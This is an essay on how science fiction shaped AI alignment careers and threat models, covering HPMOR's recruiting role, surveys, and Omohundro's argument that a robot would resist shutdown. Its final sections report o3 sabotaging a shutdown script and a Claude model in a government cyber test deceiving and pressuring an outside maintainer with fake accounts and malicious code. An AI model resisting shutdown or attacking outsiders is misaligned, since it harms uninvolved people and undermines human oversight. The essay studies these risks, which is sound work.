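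The best-known survey of this kind is Stanway (2022), *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*. At Britain's National Astronomy Meeting in July 2022, Elizabeth Stanway, an astrophysicist at the University of Warwick, put up a poster with a blank chart. One axis measured how people felt about science fiction, from loathing to loving it, and the other measured its effect on their "career or life choices", from indifferent to influenced. Attendees placed 239 stickers, 93% on the side for liking science fiction and 69% on the side for being influenced by it.

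Stanway considers this strong evidence that science fiction motivates astronomers. It shows that most of those who answered believe science fiction influenced them in some way. But "career or life choices" could include a hobby, or naming software after the TARDIS in *Doctor Who*, as one group of astronomers did. The poster was about science fiction, so fans were more likely to stop and read it. Respondents could also see where earlier visitors had put their stickers, which may have influenced their answers.

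Only 37% of the 643 people at the meeting responded. If none of the others felt influenced, the share who did would fall from 69% to 26%. Stanway argues that most of the non-respondents missed the poster, which was one of about 180 in a crowded hall during the pandemic. If so, the true figure is closer to 69%. Six of the stickers were from people who disliked science fiction but said it had strongly influenced them. She suggests they may have looked up the real science because bad science on screen annoyed them.

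In Stanway's earlier survey of her own department, 29 of 36 people said they liked or had been inspired by science fiction. Several commented that science had come first, including one who had felt the same wonder at age five, reading books about the planets. Others said the Moon landings or factual programs such as Carl Sagan's *Cosmos* had mattered more than fiction. Stanway thinks astronomy and science fiction probably appeal to the same people, which would produce a high *p* even if *R* were 1.

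Other ways of asking give quite different answers. Stanway describes a 2019 study in which Lindy Orthia surveyed 575 people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*, recruited through a science news page on Facebook. Between 75% and 78% of those who answered said the series had no impact on their education or career choices. More of them might have been expected to credit it, since they were fans and most had science degrees, but the question was narrower because it was about one series and didn't mention life choices in general. *On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers, and Science Fiction* (2024) describes a French version of Stanway's survey, an online form with two scales from 1 to 10. It records degrees of influence more carefully, but it too went only to members of the profession.

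To estimate *R*, researchers would have to ask the same questions of people who could have entered the field but didn't. For example, they could compare astronomers with people who took physics degrees in the same years and became engineers or teachers. Both groups should report what they read before age 16, preferably naming a book or series before seeing a list, because a leading question can prompt a memory. Asking when they first liked science would help separate the effect of the fiction from an existing interest. Following teenagers into adulthood would be better because it wouldn't rely on memory, but it would take at least ten years.

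Enrolment figures don't depend on memory. Stanway cites, as anecdotal, a claim by the astronomer Guy Consolmagno that the original *Star Trek*, which ran from 1966 to 1969, helped to double the number of women starting science and engineering degrees between 1970 and 1974. The timing fits, because most of those students would have been between 10 and 17 when the series was on. But in 1972 a federal law banned sex discrimination in American education programs that received government money, and attitudes to women's careers were changing quickly. The number of women entering law school also rose steeply in those years, which *Star Trek* is unlikely to explain because it featured very few lawyers.

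## How fiction has brought people into AI alignment work

The story with the best-documented influence on AI alignment careers is Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality (HPMOR), a fan fiction that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010 to 2015. Yudkowsky had already co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2009 he had started LessWrong, a website where people discuss how to reason well and, increasingly, AI risk. Some HPMOR readers went on to read LessWrong, and some of those now work on AI risk. Surveys give a rough idea of how common this route is, but not of how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

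### What the novel teaches

In HPMOR, Harry's aunt married an Oxford professor, so Harry arrives at the school of magic with a good education in science. He investigates magic through experiments, such as testing whether spells still work when someone mispronounces them.

On the train to school, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 follow a rule, and asks her to work it out by suggesting sets of three numbers. She suggests sets that fit her guess, hears that they follow the rule, and still gets the rule wrong. The rule is that each number is larger than the last. The psychologist Peter Wason published this experiment in 1960, and Yudkowsky uses it to teach readers to look for cases that would prove their ideas wrong. Other chapters explain why people underestimate how long their plans will take, or why they hold on to beliefs they have stopped acting on.

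The novel also promotes an attitude it calls "heroic responsibility". Harry thinks that someone who sees a disaster coming should make sure it doesn't happen, and that telling a teacher isn't enough. This attitude could influence a reader's choice of career more than any lesson about statistics.

Very little of the book concerns AI. The clearest reference is a joke in a late chapter, where a magic mirror has "coherent extrapolated volition" written on it backwards, Yudkowsky's name for a goal he once proposed giving to a very powerful AI. Someone could finish all 122 chapters without learning why an AI system might escape human control.

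The stories in experiments on narrative persuasion changed readers' beliefs about the subject of the plot. By contrast, HPMOR readers who come to believe that AI is dangerous mostly get that belief later, from essays and conversations.

### From the novel to a job

Readers who went from the novel into alignment work usually began by following Yudkowsky's pen name, Less Wrong, to the website of the same name, which he also mentioned in a few author's notes. There they could read the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning, some of which are about AI. Some readers then met others through the site or at its local meetups. A few attended workshops that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and then applied for jobs or grants.

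People drop out at every step. In LessWrong's 2023 user census, 38% said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, 40% had been to at least one meetup, and 16% worked or studied in AI. People who fill in a long census are probably keener than the average visitor, and most jobs in AI are not in alignment, so the share of HPMOR readers who end up in alignment must be far smaller than any of these figures.

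One newcomer described the early part of this path in LessWrong's *Open Thread Autumn 2025* (2025). They had discovered the site through the novel HPMOR and were starting a university group for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. In the same comment, they mentioned recently losing their religious faith and credited "taking death seriously" with changing how they spent their time. The novel led them to the site, but losing their faith may have done more to motivate them.

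### What the founders read

Several founders of AI organisations credit fiction with shaping their ideas, though what they took from it was seldom a concern for safety.

Yudkowsky has written that at sixteen he read Vernor Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* and decided to devote his life to creating greater-than-human intelligence. The passage that struck him was in Vinge's commentary on a story, not in the story itself, and described how Vinge had tried and failed to imagine the world after such an intelligence was created. When Yudkowsky co-founded his institute in 2000, it aimed to bring that intelligence about sooner, and he turned to making it safe only afterwards. Vinge's book may have led him to superintelligence, but not directly to alignment.

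Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has called Iain M. Banks's Culture novels formative. The novels depict a rich civilisation in which people live comfortably alongside far more intelligent machines, so they give readers at least as much reason to build such machines as to fear them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses one of the novels in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he also warns that writing about AI can sound too much like science fiction. His discussion shows that he values the book, but not that it influenced his career.

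Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, which announced it had modelled its chatbot Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Musk has said this comic novel helped him through a teenage crisis about the meaning of life. But when he warned in 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a work of philosophy by Nick Bostrom.

These accounts, like Engelberger's of Asimov, come from successful people looking back years later. Many other people born in the 1970s and 1980s read Banks or Douglas Adams and went into unrelated work.

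### Open Philanthropy's survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, surveyed 217 people about how they had come to their work. Most worked, or were interested in working, on "longtermist" causes, which aim to improve the distant future. These causes include preventing engineered pandemics as well as reducing AI risk, so the results don't describe alignment researchers alone. Many respondents belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

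Eli Rose, who ran the survey, read each person's account of how they first came across these ideas and used some judgement to tag it with a source. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR and the person loved it and then spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the book, reasoning that anybody could have recommended it but no other book could have taken its place. Rose credited the friend only if the friend had contributed a lot more to the experience, and acknowledged that this rule might be unwise.

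Rose's tagging rule affects how important fiction looks. Another person was involved in 36% of first contacts, but Rose tagged only about 26% as personal contacts. For about one respondent in ten, then, someone else helped but Rose credited a book, a website or another source. If a friend who recommended HPMOR would otherwise have recommended *Superintelligence*, HPMOR may have made little difference.

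Even under this rule, personal contact was the most common source. HPMOR and LessWrong each accounted for a somewhat larger share of first contacts than in a much bigger survey of effective altruists that year.

Open Philanthropy also asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do, and the table shows how they divided the credit. The first row covers 34 organisations, written works and meeting places that the survey asked about. The second row covers answers to an open question about the most important influences in their lives, including people they had dealt with directly.

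| | Organisations | Specific people | Written works | Groups and forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed influences | 60–70% | Not included | 20–30% | 10–20% |
| People included | About 40% | About 30% | About 15% | About 10% |

Yudkowsky's writing was among the seven influences that did best across several measures, along with the writing of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. The published results don't separate HPMOR from his essays. In the second row, all written works together received about 15% of the credit, so HPMOR's direct share must be smaller. It could still have mattered more than this suggests, because readers might have credited a friend or employer they found indirectly through the novel.

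These answers depend heavily on the question format. Open Philanthropy reported that it ranked first or second when respondents chose influences from a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. Respondents also knew that the funder could see their names. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth contradicted themselves. They had called an influence one of the most important in their lives, but later left it out and chose a different one from the list.

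The survey does contain some evidence about what would have happened without a particular influence. Thirteen people said they had independently discovered two parts of the community, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and only later learned that the two were connected. They would probably have become involved even if they had missed one of the two. Rose hadn't asked about this and suspects it happened to many more respondents.

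The median respondent was 20 when they first encountered the ideas, and 27% were 18 or younger. Many people have already chosen a degree by 20, so a novel they read then is more likely to influence how they use their education than what they study. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age for them to hear about the ideas. But the survey only included people who had stayed involved, so it missed those who heard about the ideas at 16 and lost interest.

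### Whether people still arrive this way

LessWrong's *Surveys* page lists censuses of the site's users going back to 2009. HPMOR has nearly always been the most common answer to how people found the site. The table compares it with two other common answers in the 2023 and 2024 censuses. The blog in the table is Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, now called Astral Codex Ten.

| Who answered | HPMOR | Alexander's blog | A friend |
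|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, everyone | 28.5% | 16.3% | 11.1% |
| 2023, in the community for up to five years | 21.5% | 18.5% | 12.9% |
| 2024, everyone | 21.9% | 17.3% | 12.7% |
| 2024, in the community for up to a year | 19.0% | 21.4% | 4.8% |

HPMOR was still bringing people to the site almost ten years after Yudkowsky finished it. The last row is based on only 42 people, eight of whom named the novel, so the true share among newcomers could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. The fall between 2023 and 2024 is barely larger than chance would usually produce, and it could also have come from a change in who answered, since the number of respondents dropped from 558 to 279.

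Fiction other than HPMOR has brought in hardly anyone. About 1% of people chose it when the census offered it as a separate answer. Other writers have tried to teach reasoning through fan fiction, but HPMOR became famous among Harry Potter fans who had never heard of LessWrong, so its success is weak evidence of what a new novel could do.

*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) describes the demographic answers as "our best view into who's using the site". They are a much poorer guide to who works in alignment, because many alignment researchers don't use LessWrong and most of its users don't do alignment research.

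HPMOR's counterfactual influence has probably shrunk, even if it still attracts as many people as before. Half of the respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey had encountered these ideas by 2015, when few people outside a small community discussed them. A student who reads the novel today has probably also heard about AI risk in the news or from a lecturer.

### Copies for mathematics competitors

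Some people have used HPMOR to reach talented students. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, recommended a $28,000 grant to Mikhail Yagudin. The money was for printed copies for participants in the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg. The cost was around $43 for each of the about 650 participants.

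Oliver Habryka, the fund member who recommended the grant, argued that such competitions select strongly for intelligence and, more weakly, for conscientiousness and creativity. The students were also young enough that most hadn't chosen a university, so he thought an entertaining book that taught scientific and quantitative thinking could help them make better decisions about their own lives and humanity's future. He preferred mathematics competitions partly because summer programmes for mathematically gifted students already existed and could take in those the book inspired. He based his view of how HPMOR affects readers on his own observations and his ideas about teaching rationality, not on a study.

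One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the fund published its reasons, assumed that most recipients wouldn't read the book, or would enjoy it without caring about its message. Even if that was true, the grant could still be worthwhile. If one of the 650 students became an alignment researcher because of the gift, the fund would have paid $28,000 for that result, less than many researchers earn in a year. But if each student's chance of doing so was one in 65,000, the cost per additional researcher would be about $2.8 million. In his argument, Habryka didn't show which figure was closer to the truth.

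Another commenter suggested printing only the first volume and spending the rest of the money on an audio version and a guide to what readers could do next. Habryka replied that a single volume would seem a much smaller prize, and that having to request the others would stop more people than the length of the full set would. Owners of a full set could also lend it to friends.

Habryka thought that anyone trying to change the course of young people's lives should respect their autonomy and avoid putting social pressure on them. He relied on the olympiads' organisers, who had experience protecting minors. He considered his lack of knowledge about Yagudin's team the weakest part of the case. He took some comfort in believing that the team was coordinating with the people behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR, but the organiser of that printing later said this was false.

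The 2020 International Olympiad then took place remotely because of the pandemic. The same organiser doubted that Yagudin's team could even contact the students who had received books.

Contact details alone wouldn't have been enough to measure an effect this rare. Suppose one student in 650 would go into alignment without the book, and two in 650 would with it. The number of students needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

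16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / (difference)² = 16 × 0.0023 / 0.00154² ≈ 15,600

where *p* is the average of the two rates. Even a gift that doubled recruitment would go unnoticed in any realistic experiment with olympiad participants.

### The Russian printing

The Russian edition was a much larger project. Mikhail Samin, who now runs two small nonprofits on AI safety and governance, funded it through what he describes as the most successful crowdfunding campaign in Russian history. The campaign paid for 21,000 three-volume copies, or 63,000 books, without money from effective altruist funders.

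In December 2022 the project began sending copies of the novel to winners of academic olympiads who asked for them. Many also requested *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, or *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem. If one of these students later works on AI safety, Russell's book may have contributed more to that choice than the novel did.

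*No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* reports that 1,500 winners of Russian and international competitions in mathematics, computing and the sciences had received HPMOR by January 2025. More than 60 of them had won medals at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. The project had also sent 2,126 copies to Russian libraries. But the only follow-up had been an email telling some winners who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows.

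The post was a request for a Russian speaker who understood AI risk to contact the most promising winners, briefly explain the danger and offer them a call. One commenter said the plan "screams 'cult tactic'" and asked whether the aim was to identify valuable targets and get them to help the community. The organiser replied that capable people should learn about what may be humanity's most important problem and then decide for themselves whether to work on it.

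How fair the criticism is depends on what the students knew when they asked for the book. An email about AI would hardly surprise anyone who also requested *Human Compatible*, but it might surprise a student who only wanted a clever Harry Potter story. The organiser preferred giving books to students rather than to school libraries, partly because this provided the students' contact details. Being contacted unexpectedly could put off some of the students the project most wanted to reach.

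One commenter warned that the book would no longer feel like a prize for winning a competition if every hotel had a copy. Another recommended a mathematics tournament that attracts gifted students from remote towns, who may never reach the national finals. A volunteer had already made a puzzle for cybersecurity finalists who hadn't won, and sent the book to those who solved it.

### Liking the book and changing career

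On May 1, 2026, Samin published *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*, which reports that more than half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. That is impressive for a very long novel that many of them received as a prize. However, readers who gave up early were probably less likely to rate the books. If a fifth of recipients rated them, for example, the perfect scores might represent little more than a tenth of all recipients.

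The ratings also don't measure whether readers went on to careers in AI alignment. To do so, a student who loves HPMOR has to become interested in AI risk, find the arguments convincing, believe they can help, and get a position, which for a Russian student may mean moving abroad. The post still includes a request for ideas about what to do with "these very capable people who've read HPMOR", so the project apparently had no established way to help them with the later steps. The crowdfunding had run out by then, and the organisers were using their own money to send out the remaining 5,500 copies.

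The project could randomize the order of delivery to test whether the novel moves readers towards the alignment field, which ratings can't show. Suppose 1,500 students request the book, and the project sends it to a randomly chosen half immediately and to the others a year later. Just before the second delivery, it could ask everyone whether they had read an essay on alignment or applied to a course on it. With 750 students in each group, the project would probably detect a rise from 5% to 9% in the share who had applied. It still wouldn't be measuring the novel's effect on careers.

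### Whom the book attracts and repels

HPMOR doesn't appeal to everyone. It is more than 600,000 words long and works best for people who already know Harry Potter. Its eleven-year-old hero lectures adults about their mistakes, and some readers find him inspiring while others find him arrogant. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, an earlier discussion of the spare copies, one commenter argued for giving them to mathematics and computing students because people with "nerdy/futurist personalities" are a natural fit for the book. The commenter thought visitors to a Harry Potter convention would be more likely to read it but less likely to influence the world.

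Open Philanthropy's survey gives some indirect evidence that this culture puts people off. Rose classified 10 of the 34 listed influences as connected to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong. Respondents more often felt negatively about these influences than about the others, and more often said they had hindered the good they could do. Some rationalist influences still scored very well, and the result is for the whole group, not HPMOR in particular.

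The survey probably understates the problem because it missed people who disliked the culture enough to leave. Suppose HPMOR brings 30 people into alignment who wouldn't have joined otherwise, but puts off 20 who would have. The field gains ten people, while a survey of its members could include only the 30. If most of the 30 are programmers and most of the 20 are lawyers or social scientists, the field also ends up with a narrower range of skills.

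In LessWrong's 2024 census, 92% of respondents were male at birth, 58% worked in or studied some branch of computing, and about half lived in the United States. HPMOR may have had little to do with this unusual mix, because a website about reasoning and AI would attract many programmers anyway. The census organisers could check this by comparing people who came through the novel with those who came through a friend or a blog. The 2019 grant might have made the field slightly more gender-balanced, since one of its two competitions was for girls.

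Other routes into the field are selective too. In Open Philanthropy's survey, respondents credited the effective altruism groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard with 40% to 55% of the total benefit they attributed to such groups. HPMOR is free online, so even teenagers with no chance of attending these universities can read it.

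## How fiction has shaped the dangers researchers expect

HPMOR readers who went into alignment work mostly learned about the dangers of AI from essays and conversations. Critics often suspect that the ideas in those essays came from older fiction. Long before anyone wrote a technical paper about them, plays and films depicted machines that surpass their makers, resist shutdown and take over.

When a threat model resembles an older story, the researcher may have taken the idea from the story. But a researcher can also reach the same idea independently, for example by working out what follows from an assumption about rational choice. Or the idea can come from asking what a film gets wrong. Lectures, citations and memoirs sometimes show which happened. It also helps to remove the fiction from the argument and check whether the conclusion still follows.

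### *Erewhon* and Turing's lecture

The clearest case of borrowing from fiction is a 1951 lecture by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) gives more evidence linking Turing to the novel *Erewhon*. Turing listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. His mother recalled that he was fond of the novel in his late teens and that it "possibly set him to think" about building an intelligent machine. She wrote this after his death, and "possibly" suggests she was guessing.

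Even here, Turing seems to have borrowed Butler's outcome, in which machines take control, more than his reasoning. Turing's own reasons for expecting that outcome don't depend on Butler. It is unclear how far he meant the lecture as a warning. Gonçalves reads it as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their jobs. But in a radio talk the same year, Turing called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and considered whether people could keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

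Samuel Butler based his idea of a machine takeover on Darwin's theory of evolution. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes how writers began applying the theory to technology almost as soon as Darwin published it. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, a New Zealand newspaper printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which treats machines as a new form of life that is evolving much faster than animals. In the letter, machines take over without a war, as people spend more and more of their time tending them and eventually become their servants.

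Researchers sometimes find a text that anticipates their views only after they have formed them. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* (2025) reports that Butler's letter circulated on social media again after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy shared it. A reader who already knew today's arguments and first saw the letter then might consider it a prophecy, but could not have learned those arguments from it.

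### Čapek's revolt and Asimov's rules

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the plot in which robots rise up and kill nearly everyone. Čapek's robots are artificial people whom a company sells as cheap workers. A visitor who pities them persuades one of the company's scientists to make some of them more human, and these robots come to resent their masters. In the threat models of alignment research, by contrast, a system can be dangerous without resenting anyone, like the agent that was trained to collect a coin but learned to go to the wrong place.

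*R.U.R.* also depicts a slower danger than the robot revolt that later films mostly copied. Before the revolt, people have stopped having children, because robots do all the work and humans have become superfluous.

The play's best-documented influence on ideas about AI safety is indirect, through the three laws Asimov gave his robots in response to plots like the play's. The first law says a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. The second says it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third says it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Clarke treats Asimov's stories as a thought experiment about whether rules like these could reliably control real machines.

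In the stories, the laws often go wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool. The pool is dangerous to the robot, whose designers have strengthened its drive to protect itself. The robot backs away when self-protection outweighs obedience near the pool, then returns once it is far enough away for obedience to prevail. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two rules balance, while the men run out of time. This happens even though both rules are sensible and the robot follows them faithfully.

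An engineer could learn from this story that rules interact, but later arguments against controlling AI by rules have other grounds. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, names Asimov's Laws as an example of building rules into a machine's mind. He argues on economic grounds that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the dangerous machines.

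### Vinge as novelist and forecaster

Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, so his case is harder to classify as research or fiction. In an essay he presented at a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity.

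Vinge's main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought it would be impractical to keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners who think a million times faster than their captors. Each year of planning, as the prisoners experienced it, would take about 32 seconds of the captors' time.

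Vinge's essay cites a story by Greg Bear in which the world changes within hours, and stories in which governments outlaw thinking machines. The magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits these references and the one to Asimov but makes much the same argument, so the fiction illustrated Vinge's case rather than supporting it.

Fiction may still have helped Vinge think of the case. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first published piece on the Singularity to January 1983, when he was already an established novelist. He had tried to imagine a world after superhuman intelligence and failed. He believed that other writers had the same trouble and may have been the first to feel the effects of the idea, because their extrapolations kept ending in a future they couldn't describe.

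Good acknowledged fiction's influence more openly. His original paper includes the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. He then remarks that people seldom make this point outside science fiction, and adds, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Vinge quotes the condition but omits these remarks.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In a 2008 conference talk, which he later posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its makers designed it very carefully, because it can't win games while it is off. Machines that resist being turned off are a familiar plot in fiction, but his argument doesn't depend on fiction.

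The argument uses expected utility, the standard economic account of rational choice. Suppose the robot cares only about winning, and expects to win *N* more games if it keeps running. There is a probability *q* that someone will switch it off before it plays any of them. Disabling the switch would take time in which it could have won *c* games. Its expected wins are

leave the switch alone: (1 − *q*)*N*

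disable the switch: *N* − *c*

so it does better by disabling the switch whenever *qN* is greater than *c*. If *N* is 1,000, *q* is 10% and *c* is 5, the robot expects 900 wins if it leaves the switch alone and 995 if it disables it. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike anyone.

The same reasoning applies to resources, because more computing power or money helps with most goals. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro calls such subgoals "drives" because very different systems would share them. Philosophers and alignment researchers now call this pattern instrumental convergence. Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts them. In the example, if touching the switch carried a penalty worth more than 95 wins, the robot's preference would reverse, provided it couldn't find a way around the penalty.

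A comparison with Asimov supports the view that Omohundro didn't simply translate science fiction into mathematics. Asimov's engineers had to give their robots a law telling them to protect themselves, whereas Omohundro's robot protects itself without being told to. Omohundro may have seen *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. That could explain why he thought of the question, but it doesn't affect whether the inequality is correct.

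People can reasonably dispute whether real AI systems behave like the robot. A system that only answers its current question and has no goals for the future would lose nothing by being turned off. Omohundro recalls in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that members of his audiences stood up red in the face and screamed at him, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic.

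### Two warnings about stories

Some of the people who did the most to develop these threat models also warned against learning about the future from fiction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) describes a "good-story bias", in which people whose sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels overestimate dangers that make good stories and underestimate boring ones. He suggests that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning and with nothing to replace it, though this might be much more likely than heroes fighting off robot warriors.

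Bostrom concludes that correcting for the bias should shift probability towards the undramatic ways humanity could die out, and might raise the estimate of total risk. Sceptics can also use the bias to argue that people take robot uprisings too seriously. Bostrom supposes that the bias exists and offers no measurements of it. The experiments described earlier make it plausible, since they show that readers absorb claims from fiction, but none tested whether films make people underestimate the chance of a sudden extinction.

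In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) says that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first response was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He complains that people treated the films as historical cases rather than prophecies, as if a machine had once started a nuclear war on some other planet and the question was whether it would happen again here.

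Stories are unreliable forecasts partly because a novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%. The novelist must then add many details to make the scene convincing, and each detail makes the whole story less probable. If a plot depends on ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

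Yudkowsky also objects to the question "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" because it skips most of the evidence needed to single out that future. He calls the film's future a "100-bit proposition", meaning one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it would take 98 bits to narrow them down to four and only two more to pick the right one. Someone who starts with *The Matrix* is arguing about the last two bits without having the first 98.

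Yudkowsky admits to having treated fiction as evidence himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much smarter, someone mentioned a character in a Vinge novel who had such a connection and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was defending a forecast with details about a fictional character.

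Some researchers seem to have developed their views partly in reaction against fiction. Yudkowsky worried that *The Matrix* makes people imagine a long struggle against robot armies, when a superintelligence might win at once, and distracts them from how many different kinds of mind an AI could have. But this reaction can go too far. A researcher embarrassed by *The Terminator* might avoid studying military AI for that reason alone, even though a danger's appearance in a film isn't evidence against it.

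### What plots favor and what they leave out

A thriller usually needs someone to oppose the hero, so a dangerous machine in a film tends to have a personality and a grudge. The hero must have some chance of winning, so the machine can't be too clever. Someone also has to survive the disaster so that the audience has a character to follow. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that fiction rewards drama, "not sensible, prudent problem solving".

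Superhuman intelligence is especially hard to write stories about, because if a machine can outthink everyone, the story may end almost immediately. In an annotated reprint of his essay, Vinge says that science fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that such machines are possible or keeping them away from the plot.

Gradual loss of control is hard to dramatize because there may be no single scene in which it happens. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve small loans, then large ones, because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Its competitors follow. Ministries do the same with benefits and budgets, and after twenty years nobody understands these decisions well enough to take back control of them. Each step was reasonable, no machine rebelled, and it is hard to identify anything a hero could have destroyed to prevent the outcome.

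Fiction has occasionally depicted slow dangers, though most people know the famous films better than these stories. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that run the world economy quietly move people who oppose them out of positions of influence, for humanity's own good. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is about people who depend on a machine they no longer know how to repair.

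### The objection that it is all science fiction

Critics of research on extinction risk often say that it belongs in science fiction, but they mean different things by this. Some object to where powerful people get their ideas. On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed an essay in which the novelist Charles Stross argues that Silicon Valley billionaires who grew up on old science fiction have mistaken dystopian novels for instruction manuals. Bender and Hanna also argue that talk of all-powerful AI, whether hopeful or fearful, makes the technology seem more capable than it is and distracts from the harm it already does.

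Others say that people who expect these dangers misunderstand how machines work. In the 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator", the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that evolution gave animals the instincts to survive and dominate, and that AI, which didn't evolve, has no such instincts unless someone builds them in. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University project blog, criticized Omohundro directly.

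The usual reply is that where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Wells wrote about both atomic bombs and an invasion from Mars, and only the bombs became real. Omohundro's inequality would still hold for his robot even if every alignment researcher had first encountered the idea of a machine resisting shutdown in *2001*.

This reply works only for people who have an argument. If someone finds an AI takeover plausible but can't say how it would happen, the feeling is their only evidence, so its likely source matters a great deal. Other people sharing the feeling adds little evidence if they all saw the same films. Zador and LeCun's objection doesn't depend on where the idea came from, so it needs a different answer. Omohundro's answer is that a goal can give a machine a reason to keep running even if it has no survival instinct. Which view is closer to the truth depends partly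 on what AI systems do.

### What AI models have done

In 2025 the research group Palisade tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. Researchers gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems, warned it that the computer would shut down before it could finish, and told it to allow the shutdown. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script.

The model's behavior resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot, but conflicting instructions may explain it. The model was told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which came first. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. This counts against a strong drive to survive. It is still consistent with Omohundro's argument, because his robot resists shutdown only to complete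 its task and would stop if its instructions outweighed the benefit of resisting.

In a more serious case in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This happened during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute, which had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

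This makes it hard to dismiss the early steps of a takeover threat model as fantasy. An AI model with no evolved instinct to dominate deceived an outsider and attacked that person's work. But nothing in the test suggests that the model had a goal of surviving or ruling, and many steps separate a malicious code submission from human extinction. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also more often described the situation as a test, so it is unclear how much better they would behave outside one.

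Fiction may also have affected the models themselves. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that deceive people and refuse to shut down. When a model does something similar, it may be imitating those stories. In that case the behavior would be no less dangerous, but it would be weaker evidence for Omohundro's argument, which implies that systems would act this way even if nobody had written such stories.

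### Which dangers researchers say they expect

Robot revolts are not researchers' main concern, though one might expect them to be if films had supplied researchers' threat models. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, 86% of those who rated the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, called it a substantial or extreme concern. The figure for AI worsening economic inequality was 71%.

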